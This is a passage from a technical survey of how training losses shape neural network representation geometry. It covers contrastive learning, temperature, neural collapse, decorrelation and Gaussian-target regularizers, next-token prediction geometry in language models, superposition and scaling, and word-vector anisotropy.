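| Arrangement | Cosines with the negatives | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangle | −0.5 for every pair | 0.09 |
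| One alone, two opposite | 0, 0 and −1 | 0.18 |
| Two sharing a direction | 0, 0 and 1 | 0.59 |

The order is the same as under cross-entropy.

Most systems apply InfoNCE to the output of a *projection head*, a small network on top of the main one, and discard the head after training. Results about the geometry that InfoNCE favours therefore describe the head's output, and the layer that people keep can have a different geometry.

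### Alignment and uniformity

With many negatives, InfoNCE separates into two parts. Wang and Isola proved that as $M$ grows, $L-\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h\cdot h^+\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{h^-}\, e^{h\cdot h^-/\tau}\Big]$$

and that the difference from this limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. The left-hand term rewards *alignment*: it is lowest when both views of every input have the same representation. The right-hand term rewards *uniformity*, and is lowest when the representations cover the sphere evenly. No encoder can achieve both perfectly on a finite dataset, since alignment shrinks each image and its augmentations to one point, and a finite number of points can't cover a sphere.

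Wang and Isola also turned the two properties into losses. One is the average distance between partners, and the other is the logarithm of the average of $e^{-t\|h-h'\|^2}$ over random pairs. Networks trained directly on these losses did as well on later tasks as networks trained with a contrastive loss, or better.

Representations distributed uniformly on a sphere spread interference evenly across directions. The cosine between two random points on a sphere in $m$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$, which is about 0.09 in 128 dimensions. But perfect uniformity also leaves no empty space between different kinds of input, so a detector for one kind will always have borderline cases.

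### How temperature divides the push

The gradient of InfoNCE pulls $h$ towards its partner exactly as strongly as it pushes $h$ away from all the negatives together. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, give each negative's share of that push:

$$r_j = \frac{e^{s(h,h^-_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(h,h^-_k)/\tau}}$$

For three negatives with cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the shares are:

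| Temperature | Cosine 0.8 | Cosine 0.4 | Cosine 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.2% | 31.6% | 21.2% |
| 0.2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.07 | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

Lowering the temperature thus works somewhat like raising the error to a higher power. Wang and Liu's network learned nothing useful in the limit of zero temperature, where only the nearest negative matters.

At very high temperatures, the loss pushes all negatives away equally and depends only on their average cosine, which is too weak a requirement to keep inputs distinct. For example, four inputs in two dimensions have the same average cosine whether they sit at the corners of a square or two at each end of a line, although the second arrangement merges them in pairs. Wang and Liu found that this loss did much worse than InfoNCE on later tasks, but became competitive when they applied it only to the nearest negatives.

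A low temperature tends to push apart images of the same kind, since these are often an image's nearest negatives. On CIFAR-10, a temperature of 0.07 spread the images more evenly, while 0.2 left recognizable clusters. Wang and Liu call this tradeoff the uniformity-tolerance dilemma.

### Adding labels

For each image, the *supervised contrastive loss* treats the other images of its class in the batch as positives. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that its optimum is a simplex with one class at each corner, the same as for cross-entropy with representations of limited length. Like the derivation for cross-entropy, the proof treats the representations as free variables and assumes balanced classes and at least $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ classes.

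The simplex minimizes the total loss over all possible batches. No arrangement is best for every batch, because the best one depends on which classes the batch contains. Graf and colleagues checked the predicted minimum with 12 points in three classes, which gives 167,960 possible batches of nine. Gradient descent reached an average loss of 12.12016, compared with a predicted minimum of 12.12015.

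Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100,000 steps with cross-entropy and with the supervised contrastive loss. The contrastive loss produced tighter classes, and their arrangement was closer to a simplex. With data augmentation, its test error was 5.7% on CIFAR-10 and 24.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.3% and 27.0% for cross-entropy.

Graf and colleagues then replaced some of the labels with random ones. With cross-entropy, the number of steps needed to fit every training label grew roughly linearly with the share of wrong labels. With the supervised contrastive loss, it grew faster than linearly, and beyond 80% wrong labels on CIFAR-10 the network never fitted them all. They attribute this to the number of attracting pairs, which grows with the square of the number of images in a class. One wrong label therefore conflicts with many other images, whereas under cross-entropy it affects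 only its own term in the loss.

In a simplex, every class interferes equally with every other. If the representations come out of a ReLU, the supervised contrastive loss is instead lowest when the classes are perpendicular, so they don't interfere.

### Reaching the simplex by design

*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that cross-entropy does not reach the simplex in practice because nothing fixes the lengths of its vectors. An existing loss, NormFace, fixes them by putting both the representations and the readout vectors on the sphere. The paper adds two variants. NTCE reverses the comparison, training each class's readout vector to match its own images over the others in the batch. This provides as many comparisons as there are images, instead of one per class. NONL also removes images of the same class from the denominator, where they would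 repel their own readout vector.

The first three columns of numbers below come from CIFAR-100. The last column is the average score of a new linear readout on the frozen representations across eight other datasets. Effective rank is the entropy-based version, which has a maximum of 99 for 100 classes.

| Loss | Effective rank of class means | Distance between images of a class | Test accuracy | Transfer |
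|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.1 | 1.05 | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| Fixed simplex readout | 94.8 | 0.61 | 72.1% | 54.6% |
| NormFace | 96.2 | 0.06 | 72.4% | 68.7% |
| NTCE | 99.0 | 0.05 | 72.9% | 68.3% |
| NONL | 99.0 | 0.06 | 73.6% | 70.7% |

Koromilas and colleagues interpret the transfer scores as evidence that a geometry closer to neural collapse generalizes better. The fixed simplex readout makes this doubtful, because its class means are much closer to a simplex than those of cross-entropy, yet it transfers far worse. Something else about the normalized losses must account for at least part of the gain.

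The advantage on rare classes is clearer. On a version of CIFAR-10 where the rarest class has 1% as many images as the most common, accuracy rose from 70.2% with cross-entropy to 77.3% with NTCE. The gain on the full ImageNet was smaller, from 75.4% to 76.7%. Both new losses need large batches to work well. Koromilas and colleagues also acknowledge that collapsed representations may make it hard to distinguish subtypes within a class.

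A network trained with the supervised contrastive loss may not need a separately trained readout. In one test, using the class means as readout vectors, with the projection head left in place, matched a trained readout on three datasets and beat it by two points on a fourth. Class means are also easier to interpret than trained readout vectors, because each is the average of known examples.

### What keeps a class from shrinking to a point

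A contrastive loss without labels treats two photographs of dogs as negatives and pushes them apart. If all images in a class had the same representation, and $n$ of an image's negatives belonged to its class, those negatives would be exactly as close to it as its true partner, and the loss couldn't fall below $\log(n+1)$. With a thousand negatives drawn from equally common classes, $n$ is about 100 for ten classes and about 1 for a thousand classes, so the lower bound drops from 4.6 to 0.7.

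Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, turned this observation into a bound. They compared a label-free loss, which differs from InfoNCE only in leaving the positive out of the denominator, with a supervised version that also leaves out negatives of the same class. At a temperature of 1, each term in the denominator lies between $e^{-1}$ and $e$, so a same-class term can be at most $e^2$ times as large as any other. For $C$ balanced classes, it follows that

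$$0 \;\leq\; L_{\text{label-free}}-L_{\text{supervised}} \;\leq\; \log\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big)$$

The bound is 0.60 for ten classes, 0.07 for a hundred and 0.007 for a thousand. They also proved that the supervised version of the loss is lowest when each class collapses to its own vertex of a simplex.

The bound doesn't show that label-free training finds the classes by itself, because it holds for every way of sorting the images into the same number of equal-sized groups, including random ones. Wang and Liu point out that the loss also stays the same if two images and their augmentations swap places on the sphere, even if one of them then sits among images of a different kind. When training does group dogs with dogs, the cause must be the augmentations and the network. Parulekar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for encoders of limited capacity, InfoNCE preserves a cluster if the encoder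 cannot split it without also separating some images from their own augmentations.

The bound also depends heavily on the temperature $\tau$, because the general form replaces $e^2$ with $e^{2/\tau}$. For a thousand classes, the bound is 0.007 at a temperature of 1 and 3.1 at a temperature of 0.2.

In experiments, label-free training recovered much of the class structure. With 100 labelled images per class, a linear readout reached 61.7% on CIFAR-100 and 72.9% on mini-ImageNet, compared with 73.7% and 81.3% after training with the supervised version. Luthra and colleagues also found that label-free training reduced the scatter within a class by about a factor of ten along the line between two class centres, but reduced the total scatter only modestly. Each class therefore remains spread out, mostly in directions that don't make it overlap with its neighbours, which is useful for studying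 differences within a class.

Two losses with similar values can produce different representations. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested this by training networks with and without labels, using the same initial weights, batches and augmentations. After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, the label-free representations had a similarity (centered kernel alignment) of 0.87 with those from the negatives-only supervised loss, but only 0.043 with those from the ordinary supervised contrastive loss. The weights drifted far apart. The similarity also fell when training continued much longer, perhaps because only the supervised network can keep collapsing its classes. The paper's theoretical guarantee of similarity can become vacuous after a few epochs, so it is too loose to explain these figures.

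### Unused dimensions

Perfectly uniform representations would spread across every dimension of the sphere, but trained networks often don't achieve this. In *dimensional collapse*, the representations occupy only a lower-dimensional subspace. This is milder than *complete collapse*, where every input gets nearly the same representation.

*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) attributes dimensional collapse to strong augmentation and to network depth. If an augmentation changes the input a lot along some direction, the pull between views of the same image can outweigh the push between different images, and training shrinks the weights in that direction to zero. Networks with several linear layers tend towards low-rank solutions even when the augmentation is weak, because a direction with small weights in one layer passes little gradient to the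 next. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) traces the collapse of the projection head to the strength and number of augmentations. The head can keep more of its rank when the main network has already squeezed the augmented directions into a small subspace.

When some dimensions go unused, all the remaining features interfere with each other more. If representations use only 32 of 128 dimensions, the typical overlap between two representations doubles from 0.09 to 0.18.

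### Variance and decorrelation losses

Another family of losses does without negatives and controls the spread of the representations directly. *Barlow Twins*, which Zbontar, Jing and colleagues introduced in 2021, computes the correlation $C_{ij}$ over a batch between coordinate $i$ of one view and coordinate $j$ of the other:

$$L = \sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The left-hand sum pushes the two views to agree on each coordinate, and the right-hand sum keeps different coordinates from carrying the same information. *VICReg*, by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, uses three terms: the squared distance between the views, a penalty on any coordinate whose standard deviation falls below a threshold, and the squared covariances between coordinates. The variance penalty rules out complete collapse. Together with the covariance term, it also rules out dimensional collapse, because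 embeddings confined to a subspace must have coordinates that are constant or depend on one another.

In the running example with identical views, the sum of squared correlations in Barlow Twins is 0 for the triangle, 0.5 when the network drops a feature and 2 when two features share a direction. The triangle reaches the lowest possible value even though all three of its features overlap. Decorrelation makes the *coordinates* approximately independent of one another, but a layer with $m$ uncorrelated coordinates can still store far more than $m$ features in superposition.

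Nor does decorrelation give each feature its own neuron, because coordinates that are uncorrelated and have equal variance remain so after any rotation.

### A Gaussian target

Decorrelation controls only variances and covariances, whereas *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) specifies the entire distribution of the representations. The method trains a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts the representation of one view from that of another. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the representations should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

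The argument assumes that the later task is unknown. Suppose someone fits a linear readout to noisy labels. The total variance of its coefficients is proportional to $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the variances of the representation along its principal directions. If the $\lambda_k$ have a fixed total, $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$ is smallest when they are all equal. For example, it is 2 for variances of 1 and 1, and about 5.6 for variances of 1.8 and 0.2.

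This reason is weaker than it appears, because an unpenalized linear readout can undo any stretching of the representation and make the same predictions. Stretching matters when the readout's weights are penalized. Balestriero and LeCun prove that unequal variances then always hurt performance on some task. Tasks that depend on the higher-variance directions benefit.

A distribution can have equal variances without being Gaussian. The argument for a Gaussian comes from readouts that average the labels of nearby points. Such an average is biased when the points are denser on one side than on the other, and the isotropic Gaussian minimizes this bias among distributions with a fixed total variance.

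Balestriero and LeCun enforce the target with a penalty called SIGReg, which projects each batch onto random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve. By a classical theorem, a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian if its projection onto every direction is a standard bell curve. SIGReg can therefore detect shapes that decorrelation misses, such as a cross of points whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A large vision model trained with this method reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear readout.

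An exactly isotropic Gaussian would be a poor target for someone looking for features, though. A sparse feature usually appears as a direction along which most inputs are near zero and a few are far from it. An isotropic Gaussian has the same distribution in every direction, so a sparse autoencoder trained on it would do equally well with any rotated copy of its learned directions. Researchers could still find features using labelled examples, but not from the activations alone.

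Networks trained this way don't reach the target. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 representations in 64 dimensions that occupied only a subspace, then adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. The SIGReg test accepted every batch that used 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used 32. Testing more random directions didn't help. The missing dimensions make the variance differ from one projection to another, but a small batch produces differences of similar size by chance. When 48 of the 64 dimensions are used, the effect of the missing dimensions is about 0.010 and the chance effect is about 0.008. With a batch of 1,024, the chance effect drops to 0.002 and the test can detect the missing dimensions.

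Das and Chaudhari found that the effective rank stayed far below the number of dimensions throughout LeJEPA training. But *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) reports that the effective rank rises towards the number of dimensions as SIGReg takes effect, so the low rank may depend on the data and training setup.

Das and Chaudhari also object to the target itself, an isotropic Gaussian, in which a vector's length is independent of its direction. When views of an image have different representations because the object is small or partly hidden, shortening those representations brings them closer together. The alignment term therefore shortens the vectors of ambiguous images, which tend to lie between classes, so length depends on direction. Their replacement, PolarReg, controls the distributions of lengths and angles but lets the two depend on each other.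 On ImageNet-100 it reached 82.4%, compared with 78.9% for SIGReg. An early version scored 81.0%, which fell to 80.0% when they added a penalty to enforce independence.

In a PolarReg network, the length of a representation also works as a measure of confidence. A linear readout was right on 76.7% of all ImageNet validation images, but on 91.8% of the 10% with the longest representations. An analysis based only on cosine similarity would miss this, because cosine similarity ignores length.

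### Recovering the true factors

Under strong assumptions, contrastive training recovers the factors that generated the data. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind in 2021. They assumed that each input is an invertible function of a hidden vector $z$, that $z$ is distributed uniformly over a sphere, and that, given $z$, the hidden vector $z'$ of the input's positive partner has a density proportional to $e^{\kappa\, z\cdot z'}$.

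With unlimited negatives, the best score for a pair is the logarithm of how much more often it occurs as a positive pair than by chance, plus a constant for each $h$. Writing $h(z)$ for the representation of the input that $z$ generates, this gives

$$\frac{h(z)\cdot h(z')}{\tau} = \kappa\, z\cdot z' + c$$

Swapping $z$ and $z'$ leaves the left side unchanged, so $c$ can't depend on $z$. Setting $z'=z$ gives $c = 1/\tau-\kappa$, which is zero if the temperature matches the scatter ($1/\tau=\kappa$). Then $h(z)\cdot h(z') = z\cdot z'$ for every pair. A map that preserves all inner products is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so the network has recovered the factors up to such a transformation.

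A linear probe could then read each factor without interference from the others, but nothing in the representation identifies the original axes. To break this symmetry, Zimmermann and colleagues assume that positive partners differ in a way that depends on the axes, for example by large changes in a few factors instead of small changes in all of them. If the similarity function matches this pattern, they can recover the individual factors up to order, sign and scale. Non-negative contrastive learning breaks the symmetry by changing the network instead. Also in 2021, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues made weaker assumptions about the data. They showed that the factors augmentation never changes can be recovered as a group, though they may be mixed together.

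Real data violate most of these assumptions. Factors such as "December" and "Christmas" are correlated, so they aren't spread evenly over a sphere. Augmentations also change some factors more than others, since a crop can move a dog across the picture but can't change its breed. As Luthra and colleagues note, many proofs that contrastive training recovers clusters assume that two views of an image are independent once their cluster is known, but two crops of one photograph share the same dog, lighting and background.

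The rotation result also requires the representation to have as many dimensions as there are factors. If there are more factors than dimensions, no representation can preserve all their inner products, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks that store features in superposition.

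## Next-token prediction with more words than dimensions

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Its hidden layers turn the preceding tokens, the *context*, into a representation $h$, and training minimizes softmax cross-entropy on the next token. The same loss leads image classifiers to neural collapse, but the derivation of the simplex assumed balanced classes, one correct answer per input and enough dimensions for all the classes.

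*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) points out that text meets none of these conditions. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's has about 128,000, far more than either model's number of hidden dimensions. Some tokens are much more common than others. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, the average token occurs about 16,000 times, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. The same context can also have several continuations. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma. Finally, most language models are trained for at most a few passes over their data, so training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum.

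The minimum loss is the entropy of the data, which isn't zero because the target for a context is a distribution over next tokens. If a comma follows 75% of the time and one other token follows the rest of the time, the best a model can do is predict exactly those probabilities, which gives an average loss of 0.56.

### A finite part and a growing part

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out which geometry reaches this limit. They group identical contexts together, treat each context's representation as a free variable, and let weight decay shrink towards zero. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ that both follow context $j$, with frequencies $p_{j,a}$ and $p_{j,b}$, the logits must then satisfy

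$$(u_a-u_b)\cdot h_j = \log\frac{p_{j,a}}{p_{j,b}}$$

This difference is finite. A token that never follows the context should get a probability of zero, which no finite logit can provide, so the gap between possible and impossible tokens keeps growing. The matrix of all logits, with one row per token and one column per context, therefore splits into two parts:

$$L \approx L_{\text{finite}} + R\,L_{\text{growing}},\qquad R\to\infty$$

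The frequencies determine the finite part, while the growing part depends only on which tokens can follow which contexts. A matrix with one column per context approximates the growing part. Each column starts with 1 for every token that can follow the context and 0 for every other token, and the column's average is then subtracted from each entry.

Take a vocabulary of four words, "mouse", "ball", "stick" and "soup", and three contexts:

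| Context | Next words | Finite part | Growing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat chased the | mouse 90%, ball 10% | 1.1, −1.1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| The kitten chased the | mouse 50%, ball 50% | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| The dog fetched the | ball 50%, stick 50% | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |

The approximation is exact here, according to a test from Zhao, Behnia and colleagues. At $R=10$, the logits for the cat are 6.1, 3.9, −5 and −5, so "mouse" has a probability of 90%, "ball" 10%, and the other two words about 0.001% each.

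The logit vectors for the cat and the kitten have the same growing part. The cosine between them is 0.54 at $R=1$ and 0.99 at $R=10$, and the two representations approach the same direction too. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues call this *subspace collapse*. Contexts with the same set of possible next words line up, even if the frequencies of those words differ. The dog's representation ends up perpendicular to the other two. In a larger vocabulary, contexts that share one of two possible words would instead move somewhat closer together.

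Someone comparing contexts by cosine similarity could therefore conclude that the model treats the cat and the kitten identically, although its predictions for them differ. The difference is in the finite part, which makes up a shrinking share of the representation.

If every context had a single next word and all words were equally common, the same theory would give the simplex of neural collapse. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues tested the theory on text with 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, using a four-layer transformer with 128 dimensions. They trained it until the loss was within about $10^{-4}$ of the entropy. The angles between contexts and between words closely matched the prediction. In a 12-layer model trained on 100 stories, the angles matched the simpler approximation.

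The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, so it describes which vectors attract each other but not how a real model fits them into a smaller space. It may still be useful when the pattern of possible words is simple. In the example, the growing part fits in two dimensions, and only the finite part needs a third.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use the same centred table to explain where concepts come from. They split it into singular directions, each of which pairs a pattern over words with a pattern over contexts. In a small dataset of sentences about organisms, the direction with the largest singular value separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. A simplified model trained with squared error learns directions with larger singular values first. The direction that the cat and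 the kitten share has a singular value of 1.41, while the dog's has a value of 1, so a model should learn the shared direction sooner. Many singular directions have no obvious meaning on their own, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis found recognisable categories by combining the signs of several large ones.

### Contexts that occur only once

Shared next words can bring the representations of contexts together only if the contexts repeat. A context of a thousand tokens almost never repeats, so it almost always has only one next token in the training data. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that the theory then predicts representations that depend only on that token and do not reflect similarities in meaning between contexts. But language models clearly do represent such similarities.

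They trained transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input consists of a unique number, a shade of one of two colours and a variant of one of four shapes. The label combines the colour and shape, such as "red circle". The loss treats the eight labels as unrelated, but by epoch 30, inputs that shared a colour or shape had representations that were closer together. By epoch 10,000, the simplex had replaced most of this structure. Larger models showed both stages more strongly.

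The early structure arises because inputs with a token in common use some of the same weights, so a training step that moves one representation also moves the other. A model that treats representations as free variables omits this effect. The geometry of a real network can therefore depend on when training stops as well as on the loss. Language models that see each text once might never leave the early stage, but Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis trained on the same examples repeatedly and do not settle that question. They also note that the first few tokens of a text do form repeated contexts, which could help organize the rest.

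### How far language models collapse

Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models on TinyStories, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, widths of 64 to 1,024 and a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. They treated each next token as a class and measured the properties of neural collapse. To separate the effect of collapse from that of model size, they also trained 21 copies of one small model, changing only the order of the data, and checked how much of the variation in validation loss each measure accounted for.

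| Property | Change in larger or longer-trained models | Share of variation in loss across 21 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter within each class | Fell | 19% |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improved | 3% |
| Equal angles between class means | Became less equal | 22% |
| Even spread over a sphere | Improved | 49% |
| Readout vectors aligned with class means | No consistent change | 32% |
| Answer matches nearest class mean | Improved | 49% |

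So the models moved towards an even spread, but overlap became more concentrated in particular pairs of tokens. All of these correlations were statistically significant except the one for equal lengths. They come from a single two-layer architecture trained for one epoch.

Growth in the length of the representations could account for part of the measured fall in scatter. The usual measure divides the scatter within two classes by the squared distance between their means, but Wu and Papyan divide by the fourth power of that distance. Doubling the length of every representation therefore reduces their measure to a quarter, although the arrangement hasn't changed. The class means did get longer in their wider and longer-trained models.

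*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) withdrew an earlier result of the same kind for this reason. It instead splits the variance of the representations into shares, which don't depend on length. It does this for 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Except in GPT-2 XL, an outlier, 79–91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next token. Differences between tokens of the same category made up 4–13%, and differences between ten broad categories made up 4–12%. None of these shares changed consistently with model size.

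Abrahao also shows that a popular test for a simplex, the average cosine between vectors, is uninformative. Subtracting the mean from $K$ vectors makes them sum to zero, and if they then have equal lengths, their average cosine is always $-1/(K-1)$. For example, two vectors at $(1,0)$ and two at $(-1,0)$ have an average cosine of $-1/3$, the same as a tetrahedron, even though the four classes have merged into two pairs. The measure that Papyan and colleagues used for image classifiers avoids this problem by averaging each pair's distance from $-1/(K-1)$. That average is 0.89 in this example and 0 for a tetrahedron.

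Abrahao argues that the large scatter within each token is stored information rather than unfinished collapse. If the choice between "cat" and "dog" depends on the context, then $(u_{\text{cat}}-u_{\text{dog}})\cdot h$ must vary, so the representations can't all sit at one point. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proved that the minimum scatter grows with the amount of information that the context gives about the choice. In every model tested, the differences between tokens within a category followed this amount, but the total variance didn't. The measured relationship therefore applies to the 4–13% share and doesn't directly explain the much larger scatter within each token. The theory of possible next words can explain some of that scatter. For example, "mouse" can follow both "the cat chased the" and "she plugged in the", but the other possible next words differ, so the two contexts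 need different representations.

In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% in the first thousand training steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, it then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The early peak resembles the results from the artificial languages, but the later rise doesn't.

The number of dimensions in use also changes during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this number as effective rank in Pythia and OLMo models. Effective rank collapsed at the start, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again while the loss kept falling. They reproduced these phases in small models trained with cross-entropy and found that uneven token frequencies and a narrow hidden layer both contributed.

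Directions with less variance can still be important when the effective rank is low. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, its accuracy on a set of science questions barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.6%. Accuracy fell to 15.5% when they kept only those ten.

### Superposition and the scaling of loss

The loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that overlap between feature directions explains part of this curve. They used Elhage and colleagues' network, with squared error and a ReLU on the output, and made some features more frequent than others. They varied weight decay to control how many features the network stored. The network dropped the rare features under positive weight decay, but stored nearly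 all the features under negative weight decay, which pulls every feature direction towards length 1.

If a network of width $m$ stores only the $m$ most frequent features, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. When the frequency of the $i$th feature is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1 and many more features than dimensions, the loss falls roughly as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

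If the network stores all the features, the loss comes from interference. When there are many more features than dimensions, the square of the Welch bound is close to $1/m$. Evenly spread directions therefore have squared overlaps of about $1/m$, and the loss falls at the same rate, halving when the width doubles. Liu and colleagues found this for a wide range of frequency distributions. When $\alpha$ was above about 1.5, the loss fell faster, roughly as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$, a pattern they observed but could not fully derive.

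In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared cosine between readout vectors fell roughly as $1/m$. Fitting the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to $m^{-a}$ gave $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted value of 1.

The fit supports the predicted rate, but it doesn't establish that superposition causes it. Random directions in $m$ dimensions also have an average squared cosine of $1/m$, so the overlaps alone don't show that training arranged the vectors efficiently. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of depth and width on the loss. They also mention an earlier theory that predicts the same $1/m$ rate from averaging over many noisy parameters, though they think it applies mainly to networks with excess capacity.

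The analysis also treats tokens as the features. Their readout vectors overlap, but this counts as superposition only if the features can be recovered, and the concepts inside a model need not follow the geometry of its output tokens. A direct test would vary the degree of superposition in a language model while keeping its size and data fixed.

Language models give every token a direction without negative weight decay. Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may be the reason, since a rare token with a zero vector has a higher logit than one with negative overlaps. This fits the running example, where cross-entropy strongly favoured the triangle over dropping a feature. If this account is right, reducing superposition to make a model easier to read also raises its loss, just as toy networks of the same width had higher losses when they stored fewer features.

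### Word vectors in a narrow cone

The word vectors of many language models lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarity. Researchers call this *anisotropy* or *representation degeneration*.

Readout vectors can crowd together without changing the loss. Adding $(5,0)$ to each readout vector of the triangle in the running example raises the cosines between them from −0.5 to between 0.93 and 0.98. But every logit changes by the same amount, $5h_1$, so the cross-entropy stays the same. The shift does matter in models with *weight tying*, which use the same vectors to represent input words.

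One explanation is that each training example pushes the vectors of wrong words, and since a rare word is almost always wrong, training keeps pushing all the rare words in similar directions. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this is incomplete, because the pull on the correct word's vector balances the pushes. Suppose the correct word is common and has a probability of 0.9, while two rare words have 0.05 each. Ordinary gradient descent moves their vectors in proportion to $0.1h$, $-0.05h$ and $-0.05h$, so the average vector does not move.

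Most language models use a different optimizer, Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the typical squared gradient is roughly proportional to a word's frequency. If the rare words are 100 times rarer than the common word, Adam makes their steps ten times larger relative to the common word's. The three movements become $0.1h$, $-0.5h$ and $-0.5h$, so the average vector drifts away from $h$.

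Their remedy, Coupled Adam, divides the steps for all words by the same amount. They measured crowding with an isotropy score that is 1 when the vectors are evenly spread:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Isotropy, Adam | Isotropy, Coupled Adam | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.28 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.51 | 0.86 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
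| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.34 | 0.65 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

The geometry changed a lot but the loss changed very little, as one would expect if most of the crowding is a shift shared by all the word vectors. But the word vectors matched human judgements of similarity better, with the correlation rising from 0.54 to 0.67 in the model trained on 210 billion tokens. The larger models had only one training run per setting.

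Cross-entropy therefore pushes the word vectors, but it doesn't favour a cone. With any weight decay on the readout, the best word vectors in Zhao, Behnia and colleagues' model sum to zero, which removes the shift. Other proposed causes of the cone include weight tying and the attention layers. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the vectors of frequent words move less during training than those of rare words, and argues that this favours representations with a few dominant directions.

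Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is harmful. According to *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), reducing it improved performance in some studies but had no effect or hurt performance in others. Bernas and colleagues cite work showing that some measures of anisotropy are unreliable and that spreading representations perfectly evenly can conflict with grouping inputs into clusters. Capable models can also be severely anisotropic. Among the six large language models compared in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next highest.

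Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because "anisotropy" can mean either a shift shared by all the word vectors or unusually high variance in a few directions. Subtracting the mean removes only the shift. This is still worth doing before comparing word vectors by cosine, because otherwise the result will mostly reflect the shift, which the softmax ignores.

### Other objectives for language

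Cross-entropy lets a model spread probability over several continuations. A JEPA for text instead predicts the representation of the missing words, often with squared error, for which the best prediction is an average. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) shows that when several words could fill a gap, the prediction ends up at a central point that matches none of them. For example, if word representations are arranged in opposite pairs, every pair averages to zero, so the prediction no longer indicates which words are possible.

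LLM-JEPA avoids this by adding joint-embedding prediction to the ordinary next-token loss, which keeps the representation informative about individual tokens. It trains on paired versions of the same content, such as a description and the matching code. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that LLM-JEPA outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on several benchmarks, but notes that the need for natural pairs limits where it can be used.

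Next-token prediction resembles contrastive learning, with a context and its continuation as the positive pair and the other tokens in the softmax as the negatives. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) uses this comparison to predict what a language model will represent. Two parts of one document share their author's wording and style as well as their subject, so a model trained on next-token prediction should use some directions in its representation space to encode style. Training on pairs that express the same content in different ways would encourage this less. The argument is only an analogy because the underlying theorem assumes a single encoder for both parts.

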